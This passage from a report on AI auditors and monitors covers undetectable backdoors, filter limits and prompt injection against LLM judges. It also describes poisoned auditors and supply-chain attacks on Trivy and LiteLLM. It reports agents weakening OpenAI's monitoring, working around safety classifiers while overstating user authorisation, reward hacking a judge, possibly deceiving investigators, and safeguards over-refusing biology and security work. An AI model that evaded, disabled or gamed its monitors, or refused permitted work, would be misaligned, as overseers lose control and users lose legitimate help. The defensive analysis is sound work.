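Someone who poisons web pages has none of this control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical checks can find traces of them. The backdoor scanners and probes described earlier have also found many backdoors, though researchers had planted them.

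Kaneko cites a result closer to practice, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They claim that even a tester with the weights can't trigger the hidden behaviour. This is weaker than undetectability, since a tester might notice that part of the network looks odd without being able to trigger the behaviour.

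Kaneko also cites Christiano and colleagues (2025), who studied whether a defender can recognise a trigger during deployment. An efficient defence exists if the attacker has to choose the model's behaviour from a class that can be learned efficiently. If the attacker may choose any program of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in general, assuming strong program obfuscation is possible.

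The theorems mean that no test of a finished model can assure a customer that an untrusted supplier's model has no backdoor, however many known backdoors the test has caught. The customer could instead ask the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a supplier can plant the second 2022 backdoor by tampering with those alone. Even then, it doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the procedure.

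### Filters with less computing power than the model

A similar limit applies to filters that screen prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that it is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to open, even with more processors working at once.

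In the proof, the attacker encodes a harmful request in a prompt that looks innocent, and the model has enough time to decode it but the filter doesn't. If an efficient filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, it could also learn something about the request without taking the time to decode it, which the proof assumes is impossible. The proof allows the filter's developers to experiment with the model beforehand, but it assumes the filter can't use the model's internals when it screens a prompt. It also requires innocent prompts to vary enough to conceal the encoded request.

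The first condition, that the filter is weaker than the model, often holds in practice because filters have to use little compute. But the proof uses a special model that decodes hidden messages without being asked. An attacker would have to tell an ordinary model to decode the text, and a filter could block any prompt that combines such a request with text it can't decode, though this would also block some honest users who work with encoded files.

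Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, in which more than $60 million was stolen through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. This is a good reason to keep looking for practical versions of Ball and colleagues' attack, but it isn't evidence of how often current filters fail.

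The theorem doesn't cover probes because they read the guarded model's own activations. If the model opened a sealed request, its activations might reveal the request's contents. Nobody has proved that a probe would detect them, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Ball and colleagues prove several related results:

- If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even one with more computing power than the model. The assumption here is only that one-way functions exist. Such a model is in effect already backdoored, so screening its prompts can't make it safe.
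- A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too. Some watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text, survive certain kinds of editing. A hidden instruction can survive the same kinds of rewriting.
- Some models produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In this result, neither the model nor the filter can find out in use which answers are harmful.

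The result on answers is relevant to answers like a long business plan whose damage becomes clear only after a company carries it out. It doesn't apply to answers that a reader can recognise as harmful, such as plain instructions for making a weapon.

### Coded answers and harmless pieces

*LLM Censorship*, an older paper by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), reaches similar conclusions without time-lock puzzles. It considers a filter that sees only the model's answer. If a user can make the model encode its answer with any code, and only the user knows which one, then any innocent-looking answer could be a harmful one in code. A filter that must block harmful content even in coded form would have to block every answer or none.

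This argument is only about what is possible. A bread recipe could in theory be a coded weapon design, but this is so unlikely that a filter that lets bread recipes through will almost never be wrong. The argument also assumes that the filter can't see the prompt, where the user would normally have to explain the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read both the prompt and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

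They also apply Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners face a practical version of the same difficulty but are still useful, because they don't have to be right about every possible program.

Their argument about harmless pieces is more practical. An attacker can ask for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time could classify every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. The GTG-1002 attackers divided up their espionage work for Claude in a similar way.

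Even a filter that allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. Leaking 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 questions. That many questions would stand out to an auditor that reviews whole accounts, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker must know how to fit the pieces together. An attacker who gets only single letters from a model learns nothing, because putting them in order requires already knowing the text. The danger is therefore greatest when the attacker understands the overall plan but lacks the skill to make the parts.

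### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the method with a faulty program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, so that results start again from 0 after 999. It gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add 300 and 400 safely, choose a random number, say 850, and use the program three times:

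- 300 + 850 gives 150;
- 400 − 850 gives 550;
- 150 + 550 gives 700, which is the right answer.

The random number cancels out. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result is very likely to give the right answer. This works even if the program always gets 300 + 400 wrong, because the program almost never has to add those two numbers.

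For a model that predicts numbers, the software chooses random points on a straight line through the input of interest, gets the model's predictions at those points and extrapolates from them to the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. An attacker may have corrupted the model's predictions for one customer and everyone similar, but can't corrupt the predictions at most of the random points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

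A simpler defence, also analysed in the 2022 paper, is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It fails if the attacker has corrupted all the nearby inputs.

Removal comes with a guarantee only under certain conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average. The operator can check this with a modest number of correctly labelled examples.
- The correct answers must follow a simple mathematical pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain yes/no functions, including those that depend on only a few inputs and short decision trees.
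- The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.
- The attacker may control the model but not the real-world data that determine the correct answers.

The operator doesn't need the model's weights. For linear formulas, the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas learning a new formula from scratch would require more labelled examples as the number of inputs grew.

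The accuracy requirement can be strict, though. To guarantee predictions within an error δ, the basic method for linear formulas with n inputs requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the correct answer almost everywhere. For a model that predicts house prices from 100 inputs, guaranteeing predictions within £10,000 would require the original predictions to be within £5. A refined version loses less accuracy if the noise in the real data is random rather than malicious.

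Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers to other questions give no information about the correct answer to a given question, and removing the backdoor is about as hard as training a new model. Correct responses to prompts aren't known to follow any of the patterns the proofs cover, so the guarantee doesn't currently extend to language models.

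## When the auditor is deceived, hijacked or switched off

The proofs about undetectable backdoors assume that the tester works as designed. A real auditor may not, because it is software and usually contains a language model with its own weaknesses. An attacker can deceive it, use its access to break into other systems, or disable it. Even without an attacker, an operator can make the auditor unreliable by training the deployed model on its verdicts.

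### Text written for the auditor

A model that reviews transcripts for prompt injection has to read the injected text. Its instructions and the suspect text are in the same prompt, so it can confuse the two, just as the deployed model can. An attacker can therefore add a message meant for the reviewer. If the message works, the reviewer clears the text it should have flagged.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models that grade or check other models' output. It covers 45 studies chosen from 863, and eight of them test attacks on the judging model. In six of those eight, researchers gave hostile text to a judge that was otherwise working normally.

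| Year | Judging models | What the attack achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Small open-weight models and GPT-3.5 | The judge gave a text too high a score | Up to about 70% of attacks |
| 2024 | Four open-weight models | The judge preferred the attacker's answer | 89% to 99% of attacks |
| 2025 | Three open-weight models | The judge gave the verdict the attacker wanted | 50% to 68% of attacks |
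| 2025 | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in the same study | The same | 27% to 44% of attacks |
| 2025 | Ten models, including several built to moderate content | The judge overlooked harmful text | Detection fell by 12% on average, and from 71.9% to 3.5% for one model |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4 and open-weight models | The judge accepted worthless answers as correct | Up to 80% to 90% of answers |
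| 2025 | Twelve models | The judge gave the verdict the attacker wanted | About 70% of attacks on GPT-4o, up to 100% on some small models |

The two 2024 studies are out of date, and even the newest judges in the table were released in 2025. Recent leading models resist prompt injection much better, so these figures probably overstate how easily an attacker could fool an auditor built on one of them. The figures may still be a fair guide to small open-weight models, which operators like to use for screening because they are cheap. More capable models also aren't always better judges. Larger models accepted worthless answers more often than smaller ones, apparently because they tended to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the answer they were given.

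Most of these judges were grading quality, and their instructions didn't mention possible attacks. An auditor with written rules about injection may do better. In the AgentWatcher tests described earlier, injections that included hand-written messages to the monitor succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time.

The survey also found that judges that scored one text at a time were easier to fool than judges that compared two. Most auditors score one text at a time. The wording of the judge's instructions alone changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a published result for a model is weak evidence about an auditor that uses the same model with different instructions. Keeping the auditor's identity secret may not help much. Attacks developed on an open-weight model in 2024 also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and on GPT-4 79% of the time.

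### Which defences helped

In the study that compared open-weight judges with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, attacks evaded each single defence 32% to 67% of the time. A committee of seven models with different designs did best, reducing the attack success rate to between 10% and 19%. But the operator has to run seven models, and even at a 10% success rate, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. The models also have to fail on different texts, which is hard to arrange because large models make many of the same mistakes.

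Checks for improbable text, or for signs that the judge had stopped following its instructions, missed between 40% and 100% of the strongest attacks from 2024. In the study of twelve models, the most effective defences were a separate language model that looked for attacks and a method that changed how the software split text into tokens. The separate model is expensive, and changing the token splitting made the judge worse at its ordinary work.

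Extra training can fix a weakness the developer already knows about. After researchers trained judges on examples of the worthless answers, the judges accepted almost none of them. But the researchers could generate new answers of this kind automatically, so a list of known ones will never be complete.

Al Masoud and colleagues sometimes give different figures for the same study in their text and their tables, so the range is more reliable than any single percentage. Even the low end of the range, 27% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, would be a serious problem for an auditor that missed 5% of ordinary attacks.

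### Altered rules and poisoned auditors

An attacker who can change the auditor's instructions has an advantage over one who can only write the text it reads. In the same comparison of open-weight and commercial judges, attacks through the judge's instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average than attacks through the text being judged.

The changes can be hard to notice. In a 2026 study in the survey, researchers edited a judge's written rules so that the judge still agreed with a standard benchmark about 85% of the time. The edits reduced its accuracy by up to 27.9% on a different set of questions, about whether answers were harmless. Independent evaluators also rated the edited rules higher in quality than the originals.

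An operator who retested the judge only on the standard benchmark would therefore have found nothing wrong. A digital signature on the rules would stop an employee from changing them alone, and would have stopped the change to Grok's system prompt. The signature wouldn't help if a second person approved the edit because it read well. Any auditor that works from written rules, as AgentWatcher does, is vulnerable to this kind of edit.

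An auditor can also have a backdoor. In another study, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to the attacker's work. The researchers also planted a backdoor in a safety filter, which then labeled most toxic text as safe (83.9% in the survey's text, 89% in its table). The proofs about undetectable backdoors apply to auditors as much as to the models they monitor.

### Messages to scanners in real malware

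Software developers now use language models to check downloaded code, and some malware contains text meant for those models to read. Koi Security, which sells such a scanner, found an example on npm, the registry for shared JavaScript packages. The package was disguised as an extension of a popular code-checking tool and sent passwords and keys from the programmer's computer to the attacker. It also contained a sentence, which the program never used, saying that the code was legitimate and had passed testing. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads of the package.

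Koi Security doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any scanner. Koi's own scanner looks for such messages and raised an alert because of it. Legitimate code rarely needs to include a message to a security scanner, so an attacker who adds one risks exposing the package.

A conventional analysis tool correctly flagged an earlier version of the package in February 2024, but nearly two years later npm still hadn't removed the package. It could stay available without deceiving anyone. Public databases of dangerous packages listed only the version in the original report, so programmers who installed a later one got no warning.

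### An auditor as a way in

A deceived auditor gives a wrong verdict. If the auditor also holds passwords or can run programs, an attacker may be able to use it to reach other systems.

CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews proposed changes to a company's code. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found that they could run their own program on CodeRabbit's servers by submitting a change for review. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that the server held keys for CodeRabbit's accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI, a database password, and a private key that let CodeRabbit read and change its customers' code stored on GitHub.

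Anyone with that private key could have copied customers' private code or put malware in their official releases. Amiet says one million repositories were exposed. The true number may be lower, because that figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other platforms, which the GitHub key wouldn't have opened. The researchers confirmed the access on only a few accounts, to avoid disrupting the service.

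The flaw came from a conventional code-checking program, not the language model. CodeRabbit ran dozens of these programs, and one ran outside the sandbox, the isolated environment that should have contained it. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled that program within an hour, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and had a permanent fix within twelve. It also reported finding no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. That is reassuring, but the outcome depended on honest researchers finding the flaw first. A month earlier, Amiet had presented two flaws in Qodo Merge, a competing AI review tool.

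The damage would have been much smaller if the server had held fewer keys. A reviewer has to read code to comment on it, but CodeRabbit's key also allowed changes to the code. A separate key for each customer would have limited a thief to one customer at a time.

At the other extreme is a classifier that returns a single score and runs on an isolated machine holding no passwords. A hostile text can normally do no worse than make the score wrong. A flaw in the classifier's software might still let an attacker run a program on the machine, but they would find little there except the texts waiting to be scored.

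Tools make an auditor more effective. In the audits of fine-tuning jobs, for example, the agent with the full set of tools detected more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% than the agent that could only read training examples. An operator has to decide whether that gain justifies the risk of giving tools to an auditor that reads text from people who may be trying to hijack it.

A transcript reviewer falls between the two. It may have no tools, but it usually writes an explanation of its verdict, which an auditing agent may read before deciding what to do. If the reviewer quotes a hostile instruction as evidence, it passes that instruction to an agent with more access than the reviewer has.

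### Compromised monitoring software

An attacker can also tamper with the auditor's program before the operator installs it. In March 2026 attackers did this to Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security flaws in software. Trivy isn't an AI auditor, but companies use it in much the same way. It runs automatically on their systems, often on machines that hold the passwords for building and releasing software.

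Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains how attackers used its scanner, Trivy, to distribute malware. They obtained an access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers used on 19 March to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the compromise to an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. Aqua removed the malicious versions within hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published two more.

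The altered Trivy component for automated builds ran the malware first and then the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. Testing the scanner's detection rate would not have revealed the problem. Most affected users had requested a version by its label, and the attackers had moved the labels to altered code. A user who had specified the hash of the approved code would have kept getting that code.

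Trivy's users included the makers of LiteLLM, a gateway through which a company's applications can reach many AI models. An operator may well attach an auditor to such a gateway, because all the traffic passes through it. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attackers got in through the Trivy scan of its own software. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), a public record that includes an entry from Google's open-source security team, states this as fact.

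The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the security company CloudSEK estimates the attack exposed data from more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK stresses that this doesn't prove anyone broke into them. But a stolen password works until its owner changes it, so removing the malicious versions didn't end the danger.

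LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with stronger checks. On 21 October attackers got a malicious version through that process, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). They used three engineers' accounts, one to change the process and start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete the records. Requiring a second person to approve each change gives little protection when the attacker controls both accounts.

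LiteLLM suspects that the attackers took the login tokens for those accounts from the logs of its own internal gateway, which was reachable from the internet. The gateway had recorded the tokens because they sometimes appeared in the text of AI responses. If so, the attackers got the tokens from records kept to monitor the company's AI traffic.

| Compromise in 2026 | How long malicious versions were available | What they could expose | Likely way in |
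|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 19 March | 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component | All secrets within reach of the scanner, such as cloud passwords and server keys | Credentials that Aqua had failed to replace |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | About 40 minutes | Cloud, server and database credentials, including keys for AI services | LiteLLM's own Trivy scan |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | Under 2 hours on the main Python registry, over 2.5 hours as ready-made images | The same kinds of credentials, plus browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools | Login tokens in the gateway's logs |

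In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made images were safe because those images specified exact component versions. In October, the attackers also altered the public images, and only business customers with a private source were unaffected.

### Failing open and failing closed

An auditor may give no verdict because its machine has crashed, its supplier is offline or its language model has refused to answer. The operator's software then either lets the unchecked text through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed), even if nobody decided in advance which it should do.

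*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malware that can make an AI scanner fail open. The file begins with text meant to make the scanner refuse to analyse it. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude refused however he ran it. Gemini analysed the file in its chatbot but refused when his software called it directly. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

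When a model refused, it had often begun to identify the malicious code before a safety filter, itself a kind of auditor, mistakenly blocked the rest of the answer. If the scanning software counts "no answer" as "nothing found", it will let the malware through. Cohen tested models rather than companies' complete scanning systems, so it is unclear how many of those systems would have made this mistake.

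An auditor failure can do far more harm when attackers cause it than when it happens by accident. Suppose the auditor in the imaginary service from earlier, which handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks, is down 0.1% of the time, or about a minute and a half a day. If it fails open, about 10,000 exchanges a day go unchecked. On average, these include one attack every ten days, which is negligible beside the five a day that the auditor misses when it is working. But if attackers can cause the failure themselves, as in Cohen's example, all 100 attacks could get through.

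Failing closed would block those 10,000 exchanges, nearly all of them honest. It also lets attackers stop the service by making the auditor fail. For example, a hostile e-mail might prevent an office assistant from reading any of an employee's mail. Blocking only the message that caused the failure would limit this, but an attacker might then get an important message blocked.

LiteLLM failed closed in March, though people made the decision. After concluding that its security scan had probably let the attackers in, the company stopped publishing new versions until it had checked its release process. The next version appeared on 30 March, six days after the malicious ones, and until then customers got no updates, including any security fixes they might have needed.

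### Monitoring weakened from inside

An attacker with enough access can turn the auditor off, and so can an employee or an agent that maintains the company's software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during coding tasks, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour".

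No outsider caused those incidents, so they were not manipulation. But an attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection can do whatever that agent is allowed to do, which may include changing the settings of the auditor that monitors it. The same applies to an attacker who steals an engineer's password.

Staff may not notice that an auditor is off, because a working auditor that has found nothing also produces no alerts. The more often alerts normally arrive, the sooner silence becomes suspicious. OpenAI's earlier monitor of coding tasks sent people about seven alerts a day. If alerts come independently at that average rate, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 1,100, so a silent day would be a good reason to check the monitor. An auditor that averages one alert a month has a 37% chance of being silent in any given month. It would have to be silent for seven months for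 that to be as unlikely as one silent day from OpenAI's monitor.

Even when alerts are frequent, counting them won't reveal that monitoring has stopped for a small share of the work. If someone disabled monitoring for 1% of the work, the average would fall from 7 alerts a day to 6.93, far too small a change to notice. Someone who wanted to hide one task would only need to disable the auditor for that task.

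### Training a model to pass its auditor

Developers often train models with rewards. The model tries a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. A developer with an auditor may want to include its verdict in the score, so that the model learns to stop doing whatever the auditor flags.

A model can avoid being flagged by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in a way that the auditor misses, and training rewards both equally. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. If some misbehaviour happens to get past the auditor, training makes similar misbehaviour more likely.

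Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the auditor flags 95 of them. The developer then trains the model until the auditor flags nothing. In a good outcome, the model stops taking the 95 shortcuts the auditor caught and takes only the 5 it missed. In a bad outcome, the model still takes 100 shortcuts, but all in the form the auditor misses. In both cases, the auditor's detection rate on the remaining shortcuts has fallen from 95% to zero, and the developer can no longer tell from its reports which outcome occurred.

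Al Masoud and colleagues describe a case where something similar happened. Researchers trained a model to solve problems and used another language model to judge whether its answers were right. The model discovered that the judge accepted certain nearly empty answers and ended up giving those instead of solving the problems. This judge was checking for correct answers, not manipulation, but the model got its reward in the same way, by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Anyone who read the nearly empty answers would have seen the problem, but a model that learned to hide misbehaviour in long, plausible answers would be much harder to catch.

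Training a model on an auditor's verdicts can still do more good than harm. If behaving properly is easier for the model to learn than hiding the fault, most of the fault will disappear. The auditor can't measure whether that happened, so the developer needs another test that played no part in the training. That test should also work differently from the auditor, or both may miss a hidden fault.

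A weaker version of the same problem arises without training. An operator who tries twenty versions of a system prompt and keeps the one with the fewest alerts may have chosen the safest version, or the one whose faults the auditor is worst at detecting. The selection pressure is weaker than in training, which may involve many thousands of attempts, but the chosen version's alert count will still tend to understate its faults.

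An attack on the auditor can also affect the deployed model through training. In the study of edited rules, a model trained on the biased judge's verdicts also behaved differently, even on subjects the edits had not targeted. Someone who changes a few sentences in an auditor's rules could therefore poison a model without directly editing its training data.

### New failures and moved ones

A failure is wholly new if the harm could not have happened without the auditor. Otherwise, the auditor has only moved an existing weakness elsewhere.

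Deceiving the auditor moves an existing failure rather than adding a new one. Hostile text could already fool the deployed model, and now the attacker has to fool the auditor too. If the auditor fails open or someone switches it off, the operator has about the same protection as before, unless staff have dropped other safeguards because they relied on it. A backdoor in an auditor that only returns scores has a similar effect, because it lets through attacks that nobody would have checked for without the auditor.

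The misuse of an auditor's credentials is a new failure. Before customers installed CodeRabbit's reviewer, no key on CodeRabbit's servers could change their code. An auditor that fails closed also adds a new failure, because its own outage stops a service that would otherwise have kept running. The failure is only partly new when a model is trained against an auditor, because the model already had the fault but the training can teach the model to hide it.

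Attackers can compromise both optional software and software that a company needs. A company that installed Trivy to make its software safer lost its passwords through a program it could have done without. A company that used LiteLLM, however, needed some gateway to connect its applications to AI models, and attackers could have targeted any other gateway too.

Better detection would help mainly when the auditor is deceived. It wouldn't have protected the customers of CodeRabbit or Trivy, because the attackers needed only the auditor's access.

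## False alarms, overtrust and stored conversations

An auditor can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. It may refuse honest users, and staff may trust it more than they should. It also needs private conversations to review, and someone may steal them.

### Honest users who get a refusal

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, call the safeguards "deliberately conservative". The blocked subjects included laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which biology students have to learn. One user asked Anthropic to make an exception for software that manages laboratories but does no research.

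Anthropic said its safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A biology student could still have had nearly every question blocked, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. Operators should therefore ask for false-alarm rates by subject as well as the average.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% by revising the classifier's written rules over several weeks. That figure counts all blocks, justified or not, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advises against using the model for professional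 biology research or drug development.

Biology is hard to screen because legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Constantin gives the example of a live vaccine, which researchers can develop only by growing the pathogen it protects against.

Computer security has the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how outside testers split attacks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, all of which Anthropic's policy allowed. In four sessions, the testers produced a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A classifier strict enough to block those requests would also block programmers who make them for honest reasons.

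Security staff may meet these refusals during an emergency, as Hugging Face did when closed models blocked its analysis of the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that outside investigators later had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them access to a model without its cyber classifiers. A small company with no spare hardware and no contacts at an AI developer might have had neither option.

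To measure false alarms in security work, Anthropic samples real traffic and has a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. By this measure, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The method can't count defensive work that both the classifier and the grading model mistake for an attack.

Models that resist more attacks can also refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. In Anthropic's own tests, however, Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

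An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for speakers of less common languages. An operator who sets the threshold on mostly English text has no reason to expect the same rate in Kashmiri. Suppose an auditor flags 10% of harmless messages in a language that makes up 1% of the traffic, and 0.05% in all the others. The overall rate would still be only about 0.15%.

### Handing the request to another model

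Anthropic's newer models hand many flagged requests to an older Claude model instead of refusing them. The company calls this a fallback. The rules differ by model and subject:

| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 may answer |
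| Certain work on building leading AI models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model may answer |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | An Opus model may answer |

The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

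Businesses that connect their own software to Claude have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, along with the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the code could treat the request as answered. Whether customers learn of the block depends on the business.

The Register, as cited by The Executive Brief, reported that Anthropic originally hid from users Fable 5's safeguards against helping to build rival AI models. Anthropic later changed these safeguards to fall back to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do. Hidden safeguards are worse for honest users, who may mistake a restricted answer for the best the model can give and have no reason to complain.

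A fallback does less harm than a refusal, but the user gets an answer from a weaker model. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the classifiers sent all the tested kinds of task to the older model. The conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then set off the classifier again.

Agents may also look for a way around a block. Anthropic's monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. These cases and some related ones made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

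### False alarms that somebody provokes

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and notes from earlier sessions, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Someone who can place text in another person's documents could in principle deny that person the service by triggering blocks.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that about 30 added characters could make Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, block more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker first needs a way to add text to those requests. The result is two years old and covers a classifier that outsiders can study in private, so it is weak evidence about current commercial classifiers.

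The operator's own rules can increase the damage. If the operator closes an account after one alert, a single planted document could lock out an honest customer. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those blocked by the biology classifier, even when the model has written nothing. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only for the subjects with the fewest false alarms. But if someone else provoked the block, the victim would presumably pay.

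### Complacency and alert fatigue

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully than its reliability justifies, usually because the system has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that it occurred mainly when people had other tasks to do at the same time. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

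In one of those experiments, people did two other tasks while supervising a system meant to detect engine faults. They seem to have checked less carefully when the system's reliability was constant. They noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to treat alerts less carefully as they pile up, especially when most are false. A security team can suffer from both alert fatigue and overtrust. For example, it may close 200 alerts a day without reading them properly and never look at the traffic that raised no alert.

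People who read an alert may still defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. Reading scans differs from reading transcripts, but if security staff did no better than the very experienced radiologists, they would leave more than half of an AI auditor's wrong verdicts uncorrected.

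Rao and colleagues quote a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live AI systems.

### When AI writes the investigation

The experts who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on AI reviewers. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Reading all the transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 working years even if each had been only a million tokens long.

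The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often managed other agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which Greenblatt describes as often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

In one of METR's examples, an agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. In another, an agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

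Reviewing agents made other mistakes by taking the side of the agent under review. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it gave a worse assessment, suggesting that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

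The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them. It was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But without AI, the investigators couldn't have done the work in the time they had, and Greenblatt thinks they understood the overall story reasonably well in the end. Neither source gives an error rate, which would require establishing the correct findings independently.

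Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that using AI to monitor a model's written reasoning may not be a very effective defence. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a tool that fails to reconstruct several days of activity by hundreds of agents may still do well at the much easier task of noticing that one agent has used a stolen password. But an operator shouldn't treat an auditing agent's written account as established fact, especially when it explains why suspicious behaviour was harmless.

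### How much a silent auditor proves

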